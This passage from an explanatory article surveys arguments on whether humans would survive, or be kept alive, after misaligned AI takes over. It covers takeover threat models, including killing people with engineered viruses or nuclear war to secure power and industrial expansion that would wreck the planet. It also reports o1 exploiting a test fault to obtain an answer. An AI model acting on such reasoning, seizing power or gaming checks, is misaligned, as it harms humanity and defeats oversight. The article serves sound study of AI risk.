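# Whether humans would survive for centuries after advanced AI, and whether they would be kept alive by choice

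## What it would mean for humans to persist after advanced AI

Human persistence after advanced AI means that people continue to exist for centuries in a world where AI systems hold most of the power. Much of the writing on the subject grew out of worry about human extinction, because people who can no longer outthink or outbuild their machines may be unable to defend themselves against them. If people do survive, their situations could differ greatly. They might run their own affairs, or they might be alive because some AI likes having them around or has a use for them.

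### Superintelligence, misalignment and takeover

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any mind whose thinking far outstrips that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes this definition and gives an important reason Bostrom expects superintelligence. If humans can build an AI slightly more intelligent than themselves, that AI may be able to build one slightly more intelligent again, and so on. An AI's intelligence probably depends on its software, which can change quickly, so this process might finish before anyone could intervene. The definition excludes a program that only plays perfect chess. An AI that could also plan, persuade, design factories and run armies better than any person would have the same kind of advantage over humans that let humans push other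 animals aside.

An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from what its developers intended, which can happen without any malice. Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI that people build to make paperclips and that then uses the people as raw material. Its developers wanted paperclips for human purposes, but the goal they gave it included only the paperclips. In Sparrow's account, Bostrom also allows that an AI's goals might evolve until it regards humans as a threat or a nuisance. Whether an AI is misaligned doesn't settle whether humans survive. A misaligned AI could have developed a fondness for people that nobody planned, and an AI that does exactly what its developers want could still be dangerous if the developers are.

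A takeover happens when misaligned AIs gain effectively all power without humans having freely traded it away. "Effectively all" means people can no longer switch the AIs off, outvote them or outfight them. People could also lose power without a takeover, by handing one decision after another to AIs that decide better or faster, until nobody can take the decisions back. Either way, humans are disempowered, meaning they are alive but can no longer decide their collective future.

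### Survival and control

Losing control and dying out are separate events. Humans in full control of their machines could still destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or an engineered virus, and humans who had lost all power could survive for a long time, as many wild animals do in countries that people run. People now survive largely because they can feed and defend themselves. After losing control, they would survive for as long as whoever held power refrained from killing them and left them enough to live on. Sparrow remarks that the only thing stopping a friendly AI from eating us would be that it doesn't want to, and he argues that people in that position are unfree however kindly the AI treats them.

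The two questions also differ in timescale. AIs could take control once, perhaps quickly, but they and whatever replaced them would have to keep sparing people for three hundred years.

Survival also needs a stricter definition than it usually gets, because humanity could survive even if nearly everyone now living were killed. Extinction means that every human is dead, so a disaster that killed nine people in ten, or all but a few thousand, would not count as extinction. The claim that an AI would keep some humans alive is therefore much weaker than the claim that it would spare the present population, and an argument for the first may not support the second.

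The possible outcomes are roughly as follows, from the one that keeps most of present human life to the one that keeps none.

1. Humans have power of their own. They own things, make laws or command enough force that AIs have to reckon with them, even if their share of the world's wealth is far smaller than it is today.
2. Humans have no power, but the AIs leave them to their own aims. They work, marry, worship and quarrel as they like, inside whatever space the AIs allow.
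3. An AI keeps humans for a use, whether as workers, experimental subjects, company or exhibits. Such people are a dependent stock: a human population whose size, traits and upkeep another system sets for its own purpose.
4. An AI alters humans until they suit it, through breeding, genetic engineering, drugs or upbringing, as in one ending of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*.
5. Only uploads or records remain. An upload is a person's brain, scanned and run as software. A record might be a stored genome, or a scan that nobody runs.
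6. Nothing remains.

These categories do not rank outcomes by happiness. Someone with no political power but a generous AI might live better than anyone alive today, while someone with a vote might live badly. The categories can also overlap. An AI keeper that already decides how many humans there are and what they eat has an obvious motive to change their temperament too, roughly as people did when they bred wolves into dogs.

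The fifth outcome is hard to classify because authors differ on whether uploads and stored records count as survivors. If an upload with a person's memories and plans is still that person, then a self-governing city of uploads belongs under the first outcome, even if they have no bodies. If an upload is only a very good copy, the people who were uploaded have died. A frozen genome is harder to call a survivor on any view, but someone might later grow a human from it, which the sixth outcome rules out.

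### Whose choice

"Kept alive by choice" can refer to the humans' choice or their keeper's. Often both would choose the same thing and the ambiguity is harmless, but it misleads when an argument establishes one kind of choice and its author is reassured as if it had established the other.

Humans could persist after advanced AI by their own choice or because an AI chooses to keep them alive. Suppose that several million people own land and machinery under laws that AIs also obey. No AI cares whether humans exist, but the people go on having children because they want to and their property gives them the means. In the other case, suppose that an AI maintains ten thousand people in a closed valley as specimens of an interesting species. They come to hate the arrangement and resolve to have no more children, but the AI grows the next generation from stored cells. Humans could persist this way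 for a very long time against their will.

In an ordinary year, an outside observer might have trouble telling a valley like that from one whose keeper meant well, because both would have food, medicine and a stable population. The difference appears when the humans and the keeper disagree, such as over how many children to have or whether anybody may leave. In the better case, called persistence by preference, humans live on with aims of their own because they, or those in power, want this for the humans' sake. In a dependent stock, the humans' wishes count only to the extent that they affect the keeper's purpose.

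Keeping humans alive "for the humans' sake" could mean caring about the species or about individual people, and these aims can conflict. An AI might care about the species as a conservationist cares about a rare animal, and breed people even if they would rather not reproduce. Caring about the people themselves would sometimes mean letting the species dwindle.

### Butler, Minsky and Tegmark

The idea that machines might keep people is older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter signed "Cellarius" in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. The letter applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. Butler proposed that machines evolved through their usefulness to humans, as animals did through natural selection. He thought people were giving machines more power to regulate themselves each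 year, and that this power would one day serve machines as intellect serves humans. Humans were therefore building their own successors, and once machines became supreme, man would be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

Butler expected, or pretended to expect, that this would be pleasant. Domesticated man would "continue to exist, nay even to improve", and would probably be better off than in his wild state. Butler's letter argues that machines would depend on people to feed them, repair them, dispose of their dead and, above all, help them reproduce. He asks the reader to imagine every animal in Britain except man dying at once, with all foreign trade cut off. The loss of human life would be fearful, and he thinks machines without mankind would be as badly off or worse. But Butler knew that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without help,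 and he observes that machinery was already helping to make machinery. "Improve" is also ambiguous, since a farmer improves his sheep for the wool. In the terms above, Butler's humans are a dependent stock and may be becoming an altered one.

Butler then reverses his position and demands the destruction of every machine. If this is impossible, he adds, that shows human servitude has already begun. His story is an early picture of disempowerment without a takeover, since more people spend their lives tending machines each day and no battle occurs.

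Butler reused the material in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has destroyed its machinery for fear of being supplanted. He recalled in the preface to a later edition that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. The machine chapters keep the comparison with domestic animals, but they also contain an argument that weakens it. Butler writes that consciousness was once new in the world, so another phase of mind might yet arise, as different from animal minds as animal minds are from plants, and that human experience would not help us conceive of it. If the machines' minds were that foreign, the way people treat domestic animals would be poor evidence of how machines would treat people.

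A century later, Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, made the comparison in one line. Darrach (1970) interviewed him for *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute in the 20 November issue of Life magazine. Minsky told Darrach that if computers got control of a country's economy or its nuclear defences, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. He said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

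The pages around the joke matter more than the joke itself. In them, Darrach relays a forecast in which planners gradually hand the economy over to computers because it has grown too complex for them to manage. The Defense Department hands over military strategy for efficiency, savings and speed, and diplomats eventually give up their own judgment too. Minsky argues that nobody could simply switch off a system that runs a whole economy, because doing so would be like cutting off the country's food supply and would leave America at the Russians' mercy. Darrach adds that an autonomous computer might, even without malice, write a program that overrode its own ethical instructions. Butler's humans were protected because the machines needed them, but Minsky's are no longer needed and must rely on luck.

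It is uncertain how much of the wording is Minsky's own. The article also quotes him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within "three to eight years", a forecast he later insisted was a misquotation. It is less clear whether he also disputed the remark about pets. Darrach could be careless, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* credits Minsky with a gloomier version from around 1967, in which computers within ten years "won't even keep us as pets". The remark is better evidence of what people in the field were willing to joke about than of what anyone seriously predicted.

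The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes twelve futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017) summarises them for the institute. The table lists them in rough order of how much say humans keep.

| Scenario | Who holds power | What becomes of humans |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads, with property abolished | They live in peace on a guaranteed income |
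| Libertarian utopia | Owners of property, superintelligences among them | They live beside the AIs, and property rights keep the peace |
| Enslaved god | The humans who confine a superintelligence | They gain vast wealth and technology, for good or ill |
| Reversion | Humans who have given up modern technology | They live in the style of the Amish |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state that bans some AI research | They live under watch |
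| Gatekeeper | An AI that exists to prevent any other superintelligence | They meet little interference, but technology stalls for good |
| Protector god | A hidden AI that maximises human happiness | They feel in control, and many doubt the AI exists |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI that enforces strict rules | Most of them approve |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI | Some survive, and lament their fate |
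| Descendants | AIs that replace humanity | They make a graceful exit, proud of their successors |
| Conquerors | AIs that take control | The AIs get rid of them |
| Self-destruction | Nobody | They wipe themselves out before superintelligence arrives |

In both the protector god and zookeeper scenarios, an AI could do anything it liked with people. The protector god intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling that they control their own destiny, while the zookeeper's humans know they are being kept. Humans survive in both scenarios if survival only requires that people are alive. Butler's case, in which people are kept because they are useful, has no entry of its own.

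"Descendants" raises a different difficulty because humans consent to their own extinction. Some people would not count this as a loss, because they care more about the survival of intelligent life than about the survival of humans in particular. The computer-memory expert Ross Quillian told Darrach in 1970 that if humans and machines came into conflict, his loyalty would go to intelligent life in whatever medium it arose.

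AIs get rid of people by force in only one of the twelve scenarios, "conquerors". According to Conn's summary, they might do so because they see humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. An AI that fears people could stop fearing them once it was strong enough, but one that wants the land and energy they live on would still want those however strong it became.

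## What would kill humans, and what it would cost to spare them

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt gives three reasons misaligned AIs might kill people. (Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies how to keep AIs under control.) Killing people might help the AIs gain or keep power. The AIs' mines and factories might ruin the conditions people need to live. Or the AIs might actively want people dead, or want to change them so much that little of the original person would remain.

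Sparing people would take few resources, but that helps with only one of these dangers. An AI with a very slight wish to keep people alive could set aside the resources to protect them from its factories. That wish would hardly restrain an AI that thought people might defeat it, or one that wanted more strongly to be rid of them.

### Killing to win power

An AI has the most reason to kill people before it has taken control, because they could still bomb its data centres, sabotage its equipment or build a second AI to fight it. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning otherwise. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one of them would gain from starting a pandemic. But an AI might need human allies for a while, and it would lose them if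 it killed people on a large scale.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that people would still be a threat after they had lost. Having built one superintelligence, they could build another, and killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent it. In a reply, the researcher Carl Shulman disagrees that watching them would be so hard. He writes that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human, using an amount of energy that isn't large compared with what the human's own body uses. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, also replying, accepts that a weak AI might find killing most people the easiest way to prevail. But he thinks a stronger one could devote less than a trillionth of its resources to security and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble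 from humans.

Greenblatt's readers argued with him about whether killing people would help an AI take over. One thought this was by far the most plausible path to extinction, because once an AI had enough robots to run its own infrastructure, killing people with an engineered virus would remove most of the things that could go wrong with its plan. Greenblatt answered that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that avoiding bloodshed is often the best strategy for those staging them. One objection is that an AI, unlike coup leaders, doesn't need a population to rule. Greenblatt replied that countries living off their minerals need very few of their citizens. Another reader pointed out that these countries still need foreign customers, who may impose sanctions after a massacre, while an AI about to control the whole world wouldn't depend on customers.

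The comparison with coups looks weak, since coup leaders spare people for reasons that an AI would lack. Greenblatt's point about timing is better. He notes that the AI in the *AI 2027* scenario gains power gradually. Killing people early would have provoked a stronger response, and by the end killing them makes almost no difference to the AI's chances. The dangerous period would be in between, when an AI can run power stations and chip factories without human workers but can't yet ignore human armies. Even then, it isn't clear that killing 90% of people would improve an AI's odds much over killing 30%.

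Another reader worried that an AI might start a nuclear war by breaking into military software or faking orders. If enough robots and factories survived, the AI could rebuild without people, and one that feared a rival's coup might take the risk sooner. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity and doubted that the nuclear winter afterwards would kill far more. By those estimates, a nuclear war would be a catastrophe but would be unlikely to cause extinction.

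### Death by industrial expansion

An AI with nothing to fear from people could still kill them as a side effect of growth. Greenblatt thinks such growth would kill everyone if the AI held all the power and had no internal or external motive to prevent it.

Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the heat from present human energy use at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the extra greenhouse effect. This waste heat is negligible now, but it grows with energy use even if nobody burns carbon. By the paper's equation, a little under a thousand times today's consumption would warm the planet by ten degrees. If consumption grew by 1% a year, the Earth could lose its habitable conditions within about a thousand years. Solar power also adds heat, because dark panels absorb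 light that the ground would have reflected into space, but it adds less than fusion or fossil fuel would for the same power.

AI-run industry might grow much faster than 1% a year. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that at 15% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about 67 years, when energy use would be roughly 22,000 times today's. They take the 15% from the recent growth of AI's electricity demand and apply it to all the energy the world uses. Starting from AI's own energy use, which is still small, would add a few decades. An economy that doubled every year would reach the same point in under fifteen years, and harvests would fail long before then.

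A clever AI would start its manufacturing on Earth, where the equipment is. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could boil off the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's matter into space probes (*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

An AI that moved into space would heat the Earth less, but it might build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and capture most of its light, and the Earth would freeze in the shade. Soares adds that an indifferent AI could take energy from both the Sun and the living world. He recalls, from a calculation he hadn't checked in years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. Christiano calls that gain a rounding error. He also finds a climate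 wrecked by rapid industry more important and more plausible than the Dyson swarm.

### Wanting people dead, or different

AIs might also have preferences about people. Their training data is full of humans, so a misaligned AI could learn a goal that involves them but differs from what its developers intended. An AI that wanted human approval, for instance, might rewire everyone's brains to make them approve of it. Greenblatt counts such rewiring as death if it is done without informed consent and makes the person want entirely different things. He also mentions that someone might use harm to humans as a threat.

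Greenblatt thinks such motives unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably end up caring about something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. One of his readers objected that if a slight wish to preserve people can decide what happens to them, so can a slight wish to use the Earth for something else, such as making it more beautiful or filling it with some other intelligent life. Greenblatt answered that an AI could usually satisfy such a wish and still house the people elsewhere. That answer works if the AI wants the planet, but not if it wants to alter the people themselves.

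### What people need from the Sun

The price of leaving the Earth its sunlight can be worked out with school geometry. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so at the Earth's distance its light is spread over a sphere of area 4πD², where D is about 150 million kilometres. The Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is about 6,370 kilometres. Dividing one by the other gives

share = πR² / 4πD² = (R / 2D)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

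or about one part in 2.2 billion, as Nachtrieb and Smith also find.

People's bodies need far less than this. A human body uses roughly 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) gives the sunlight reaching the Earth as about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts and the Sun's whole output as about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. The table compares these figures with the world's present energy use, and with the sunlight needed to grow everyone's food if crops turned 1% of its energy into edible energy.

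| Use | Power | Share of Earth's sunlight | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | 0.8 trillion watts | 1 in 250,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| All energy people use today | 20 trillion watts | 1 in 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Sunlight for food, at 1% efficiency | 80 trillion watts | 1 in 2,500 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 200,000 trillion watts | All of it | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

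Real farms turn much less than 1% of sunlight into food for people, because people eat only part of each plant, fields lie bare for months and animals eat much of the harvest. Cropland covers about 3% of the planet's surface, so it receives several thousand times as much solar power as human bodies use. Even so, an AI could give up far less sunlight if it only fed people than if it also kept forests and oceans.

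Leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm would also take some engineering. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does, so a gap wouldn't stay in line with the Earth on its own. The collectors would also give off infrared heat, which could cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully. They think an AI could probably solve these problems, but it would have to want to.

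### The billionaire's 77 dollars

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made this share of sunlight famous by comparing it to a share of a billionaire's fortune. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) notes that the businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and one part in 2.2 billion of that is $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it, and Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence likewise won't spare Earth's sunlight just because the amount is small.

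Readers objected that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Some added that humanity would be asking to keep what it already had, which is more sympathetic than asking for cash. Yudkowsky replies that he meant only that a rich agent doesn't spend even a tiny sum on a goal it has no interest in, and that there are too many possible $77 purchases for it to pick yours by chance. Arnault would run out of money before making three billion of them.

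That defeats the argument he was attacking, which held that AIs would leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is large. It doesn't show that an AI would have no interest in people. If it has some, how little it would give up by sparing them matters a great deal. Whether people could instead trade work for sunlight depends on what else an AI could do with the same light.

### Would any AI take all of it?

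The argument also depends on an AI wanting all the sunlight. Yudkowsky's simplest reason for expecting such an AI is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Developers would do the same with any other unambitious AI, so having built a few wouldn't stop them from building an ambitious one.

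Yudkowsky also thinks that training an AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent. His example is o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that had to break into a computer as part of a security test. The target failed to start because of a fault in the test, but o1 found a second fault, used it to launch a new copy of the target and had the copy print the answer. Yudkowsky compares this with the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn because doing so helps it win, even though it feels nothing about pawns.

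An AI that is content with a good enough result might still endanger humans, because it might build a more ambitious AI as a way to get that result. And if training leaves an AI with a hundred different goals, it will have a reason to keep seeking energy if even one of them can always be served a little better with more.

Go programs are a partial counterexample to the idea that a highly skilled system will take everything. Whether it does depends on what its training rewarded. One reader cited the professional player Michael Redmond's commentaries on AlphaGo, in which the winning program often gives away points near the end. It might let a lead of two and a half points shrink to half a point, because its training rewarded winning, not the margin. The reader said that programs trained to maximise the margin play viciously to the last move. Another reader expected customers to prefer an AI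 that explains why a task can't be done over one that finishes it by bizarre means.

These objections make it less certain that any given AI would want all the sunlight, but they do less to weaken Yudkowsky's claim that some AI would. One ambitious AI among a thousand modest ones could start building. Greenblatt similarly argues that fast industrial growth will happen if even some of the AIs with power want it, unless the others coordinate to prevent it or fight them.

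Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who also replied to Yudkowsky, asked what an AI would lose by taking the Earth's resources by force. People would resist, other AIs might stop trusting it, and the gain would be tiny. He writes that the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but it doesn't follow that this would be worth doing. The Earth's small share of sunlight therefore supports Barnett's argument, since even slight losses from a conflict could exceed it. His opponents answered that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone before any fighting began, losing almost nothing. Barnett doubts that an AI would gain so large a lead before people had built defences. His argument is stronger against an invasion than against a Dyson swarm, because an AI could shade the Earth from space without attacking anybody, and people would have to go and stop it.

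### The cost of waiting

Greenblatt thinks the main drawback for an AI of sparing people would be lost time. The AI could grow fastest by using the Earth without restraint, so protecting people would mean pausing to build shelters or doing more of the early work on the Moon and other planets. He estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

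Time matters because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and galaxies keep moving out of reach of even light sent from here. Ord calculates that the reachable region loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, or roughly three galaxies out of 20 billion. The proportion is much the same for spacecraft travelling at 2% of the speed of light or faster.

A year's delay therefore loses an AI about a fifth of a billionth of everything it could ever reach, and a month's delay loses about 17 trillionths. This agrees with Greenblatt's figure of well under a billionth. It also explains why sunlight barely matters in his estimate. Three galaxies contain hundreds of billions of stars, while the sunlight reaching Earth is less than a billionth of one star's output. In a reply to a reader, he said that giving humans an entire star permanently would be a negligible loss compared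 with the initial delay.

Christiano separately reached similar numbers, estimating a delay nearer a month than a year and a loss of between a billionth and a trillionth of resources. Neither of them has modelled the expansion in any detail, and the length of the pause is a guess. But the conclusion would hold even if the guess were far too low, since a delay of a thousand years would lose only about a fifth of a millionth of the reachable universe. Ord, writing about human settlement of space, concludes that there is little reason to rush, because waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by one part in five billion.

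The resources an AI would give up to spare humans are a tiny percentage of its total, but they look enormous when measured in galaxies. One of Greenblatt's readers objected that an AI choosing between the Earth and an extra galaxy of several hundred billion stars might well take the galaxy, however many others it already had. Whether an AI would care about the percentage or the absolute amount depends on what kind of preferences it has.

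### Earth, shelters or uploads

An AI willing to give something up to spare humans would still have to decide what to keep. Greenblatt gave the delays for the Earth and for shelters in replies to readers, and the costs are calculated from them at Ord's rate. For uploads, he estimated the cost, and the delay is calculated from that.

| What the AI keeps | What people lose | Delay | Share of reachable resources |
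|---|---|---|---|
| A habitable Earth | Possibly nothing material | Probably under a year, at most three | Under 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, at most 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| People in shelters | The natural world, and most of their freedom to move | Probably under a month or a year at most | Under 2 × 10⁻¹¹, at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Uploads only | Their bodies and, on some views, their lives | About two days | About 10⁻¹², perhaps less |

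In Greenblatt's shelter scenario, the AI expands at full speed until it has enough industry to house everyone, then pauses just long enough to move people inside before it finishes wrecking the planet. A shelter for ten thousand people would also prevent extinction, and would be quicker to build and fill than one for eight billion.

Uploading people would save an AI fewer resources than one might expect, because it would still have to reach and scan them before its industry killed them. Greenblatt thinks that once an AI's power was secure, keeping people physically alive might take anywhere from about the same resources as uploading them to a thousand times as many. Storing the scans without running them would take even less, but he agrees that an upload nobody ever runs is dead. He also counts uploading people against their will as death, unless they would accept it on reflection.

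The options that use fewer resources also preserve less of human life. An AI willing to use a trillionth of its resources to spare humans might scan everyone and then boil the oceans, and it could still truthfully be described as having used resources to keep humanity.

### When sparing people becomes expensive

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that keeping forty-one stones in your house would take almost no effort, but you almost certainly don't go out of your way to do it. Most people don't feed the nearest anthill either. Similarly, however few resources it would take to keep humans alive, an AI would have to want them to live enough to give those resources up.

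An AI that wanted to spare humans might also never get round to it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are bad at acting on very small wishes that need few resources and have nothing to do with their main business, because arranging them takes effort. He thinks an AI running a gigantic industrial programme might do better, and considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely.

An impatient AI would lose more by delaying to spare humans. Ord's rate measures the loss to an agent that doesn't mind when it gets its galaxies. If an AI instead valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would deprive it of about 0.08% of all it hoped to gain, some fifty million times as much as the patient AI would lose. A strong preference for resources near the Earth could have a similar effect. Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs would also have less reason to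 attempt a takeover, since what they gained would be worth much less to them by the time they won, and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

Even a patient AI would lose more by sparing people if it were racing another AI. Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their industry every month. If one pauses for a month to move people into shelters, it ends up half the size of its rival and owns a third of the total instead of half, so it loses a third of what it would have owned. If both paused, each would lose only about 17 trillionths of its share. Each might prefer that people survive and still refuse to pause first. Christiano thinks such a conflict, in which AIs hurry or seize resources from people in order to win, is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

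Greenblatt thinks a race between AIs would be an obstacle to sparing people only if the AIs fail to coordinate and protecting people takes a substantial share of any one AI's resources. An enforceable agreement to pause would bring that share back down. Soares doubts there would be long fights over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. That AI could then wait for people without losing resources to a rival, if its rush to win hadn't already killed them.

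## Whether an AI would care enough to keep humans alive

People rarely need horses for transport or war now, but tens of millions are still alive, partly because some people like having them around. In a discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepts that an AI with the same fondness for humans wouldn't kill them, but he thinks nobody knows how to give an AI that fondness. Christiano thinks an AI might well end up caring a little about humans without anyone planning it, and that this might be enough because sparing them would use so small a share of the AI's resources.

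### A little kindness

Christiano defines "kindness" narrowly, as the share of an agent's resources that goes to getting existing weaker agents what they want. Wanting actual cows to have what they want counts, but enjoying the sight of cows doesn't, because someone who only liked how cows look might replace them with better-looking ones. Christiano estimates that humans would collectively give much more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker agents. He is asking for only a billionth or a trillionth from an AI, and he finds it odd to be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind than people.

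Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, so this is an argument from one case. A sceptic could add that people chose to ask about kindness because they happen to have it. Christiano answers that this objection would be fair against someone who expected AIs to love art because humans do, but that any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI would kill them, even if the species was not kind itself.

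He also argues that human wants are a jumble, and that if an AI's wants are too, there are more chances for one of them to be kind. For illustration, if an AI had a thousand independent drives, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind, the chance of at least one kind drive would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the drives all came from one source and tended to be kind or unkind together, the chance could be as low as one in a thousand.

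Training may also help make an AI care about humans. Developers train AIs to imitate people, who are mostly kind to some degree, and then reward the AIs for being kind or at least appearing kind. Very little in training would work against a trillionth's worth of kindness, because such a small amount would hardly affect performance.

Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a series of accidents. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to track kinship and debts exactly, and used their own feelings to work out other people's. He thinks aliens might have had a few of the same accidents, but sees almost no chance that machine learning would repeat them. Christiano replies that having ten causes makes kindness look less like a fluke. If each cause makes a species slightly more or less kind, the differences between species should tend to average out. He adds that AIs would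 have causes of their own.

That reply works if each cause can add some kindness on its own. If kindness needs all of them at once, a longer list makes it rarer. Ten independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met, would all be met about once in a thousand tries. Christiano says the causes look additive, which seems right for most of the items on Yudkowsky's list, but nobody has tested it.

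One opposing argument did impress Christiano. Evolution shaped people's feelings while they were still fairly stupid, and hasn't had time to remove the kindness that cleverer people might find wasteful. Developers, however, keep training AIs as they get smarter, so the training could remove their kindness. Christiano doubts that this matters unless kindness makes an AI do worse in training, but agrees that enough training on cases where kindness is a serious liability would eventually remove it.

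### Giving people what they want

Soares agrees that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in exactly the right way, people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubts that an AI would do it in that way. If an AI granted every human's wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would survive what they wished for. It isn't obvious that an AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences should let the baby grow up. Soares wants the AI to be guided by what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, but he thinks this is a small part of what "satisfying preferences" could mean.

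Yudkowsky and Soares give more examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book. An AI might grant wishes without safeguards until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the moral values of the 2020s, when its training began. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous. Or it might put everyone's scanned brain into a simulation and leave, letting the first person to master the software become dictator until the stars died out. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI wouldn't care in any of these ways, and they don't predict any of these outcomes.

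Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but he would rather spend the money helping the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship, if it could do that. He guesses that people who met a young alien species would teach it friendship instead of giving it what it asked for.

Christiano answers that ordinary people check with those they are trying to help, and try something else if those people or creatures hate the plan. He imagines a weak species discussing whether humans are about to murder them, and finds it strange to suppose that humans who wished them well would do something the species considered as bad as murder. People who try to respect others' preferences usually leave them a good deal of freedom to run their own lives, and doing so doesn't require an elaborate theory of what they would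 want after centuries of thought.

Soares had in mind a slower disaster, in which the creatures approve each step but end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, much as a teenager with enough power might commit for life to a silly philosophy. After the exchange, he found it somewhat more plausible that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them in some direction it preferred, though he said only that the argument supported a probability of at least about one in a thousand.

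Christiano has the stronger argument about survival. An AI that wants to give people what they want, even clumsily, can easily find out that they don't want to die. His reply is weaker on gradual change, because people can still be led even if they are asked at each step.

It also assumes that the AI's kindness would operate separately from everything else it wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the larvae that eat their hosts alive, if they had the technology. An AI fond of humans might likewise want to change them. In the *Transcript* of a question session for the podcast Bankless, an interviewer raises the hope that an AI might care a tiny amount, and Yudkowsky replies that this is as hard to produce as complete caring. He compares it to a computer that runs Windows 11 for a tiny fraction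 of the time and an older operating system otherwise, which still requires someone to write all of Windows 11.

The comparison applies if an engineer has to build kindness into an AI deliberately. But Christiano expects kindness to emerge unplanned, as it did in humans through evolution.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks an AI might stop being kind to humans after reflecting on its values. People once cared what the gods wanted, but stopped when they no longer found gods a useful idea. A far more intelligent mind might similarly conclude that "existing", "weak" and "preferences" were confused categories, and see no reason to favour the people who happened to be alive over better ones it could create. Habryka suspects he would reach a similar view himself. Christiano considers this impartiality unusual, and closer to utilitarianism than to how most people think. He doubts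 that humans would give up 99% of their kindness to existing beings if they thought for longer.

Greenblatt imagines that humans keep control of the future and find aliens who just want to stay on their planet. He doubts that humans would do anything to them as bad as killing them. One reader replied by imagining a planet of conscious creatures whose settled moral view is that they should build a machine to turn everyone, including children, into paperclips. Many humans would want to intervene, by force if necessary. This is a good counterexample to the claim that humans respect whatever weaker agents want. But they would be intervening to keep the creatures alive, so it doesn't suggest that a kind AI would kill people who wanted to live.

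### A share or a price

An AI that does prefer to keep people alive may still never act on that preference. Another of Greenblatt's readers illustrated this with fruit. Suppose you value a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and they take up the same space in your pantry. If the pantry holds a thousand pieces of fruit, filling it with peaches is worth $5,000 to you, and giving apples 1% of the space lowers the total to $4,950.50. You would buy only peaches, even though you like apples and would happily accept one that took up no room.

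The reader thought AIs would treat people like the apples. Most AIs might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, because people feature so heavily in their training data. But keeping humans would mean giving up something else, so the two universes wouldn't be otherwise identical.

A different shopper would keep some apples. Let the value of a pantry with *p* peaches and *a* apples be

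99 ln *p* + ln *a*

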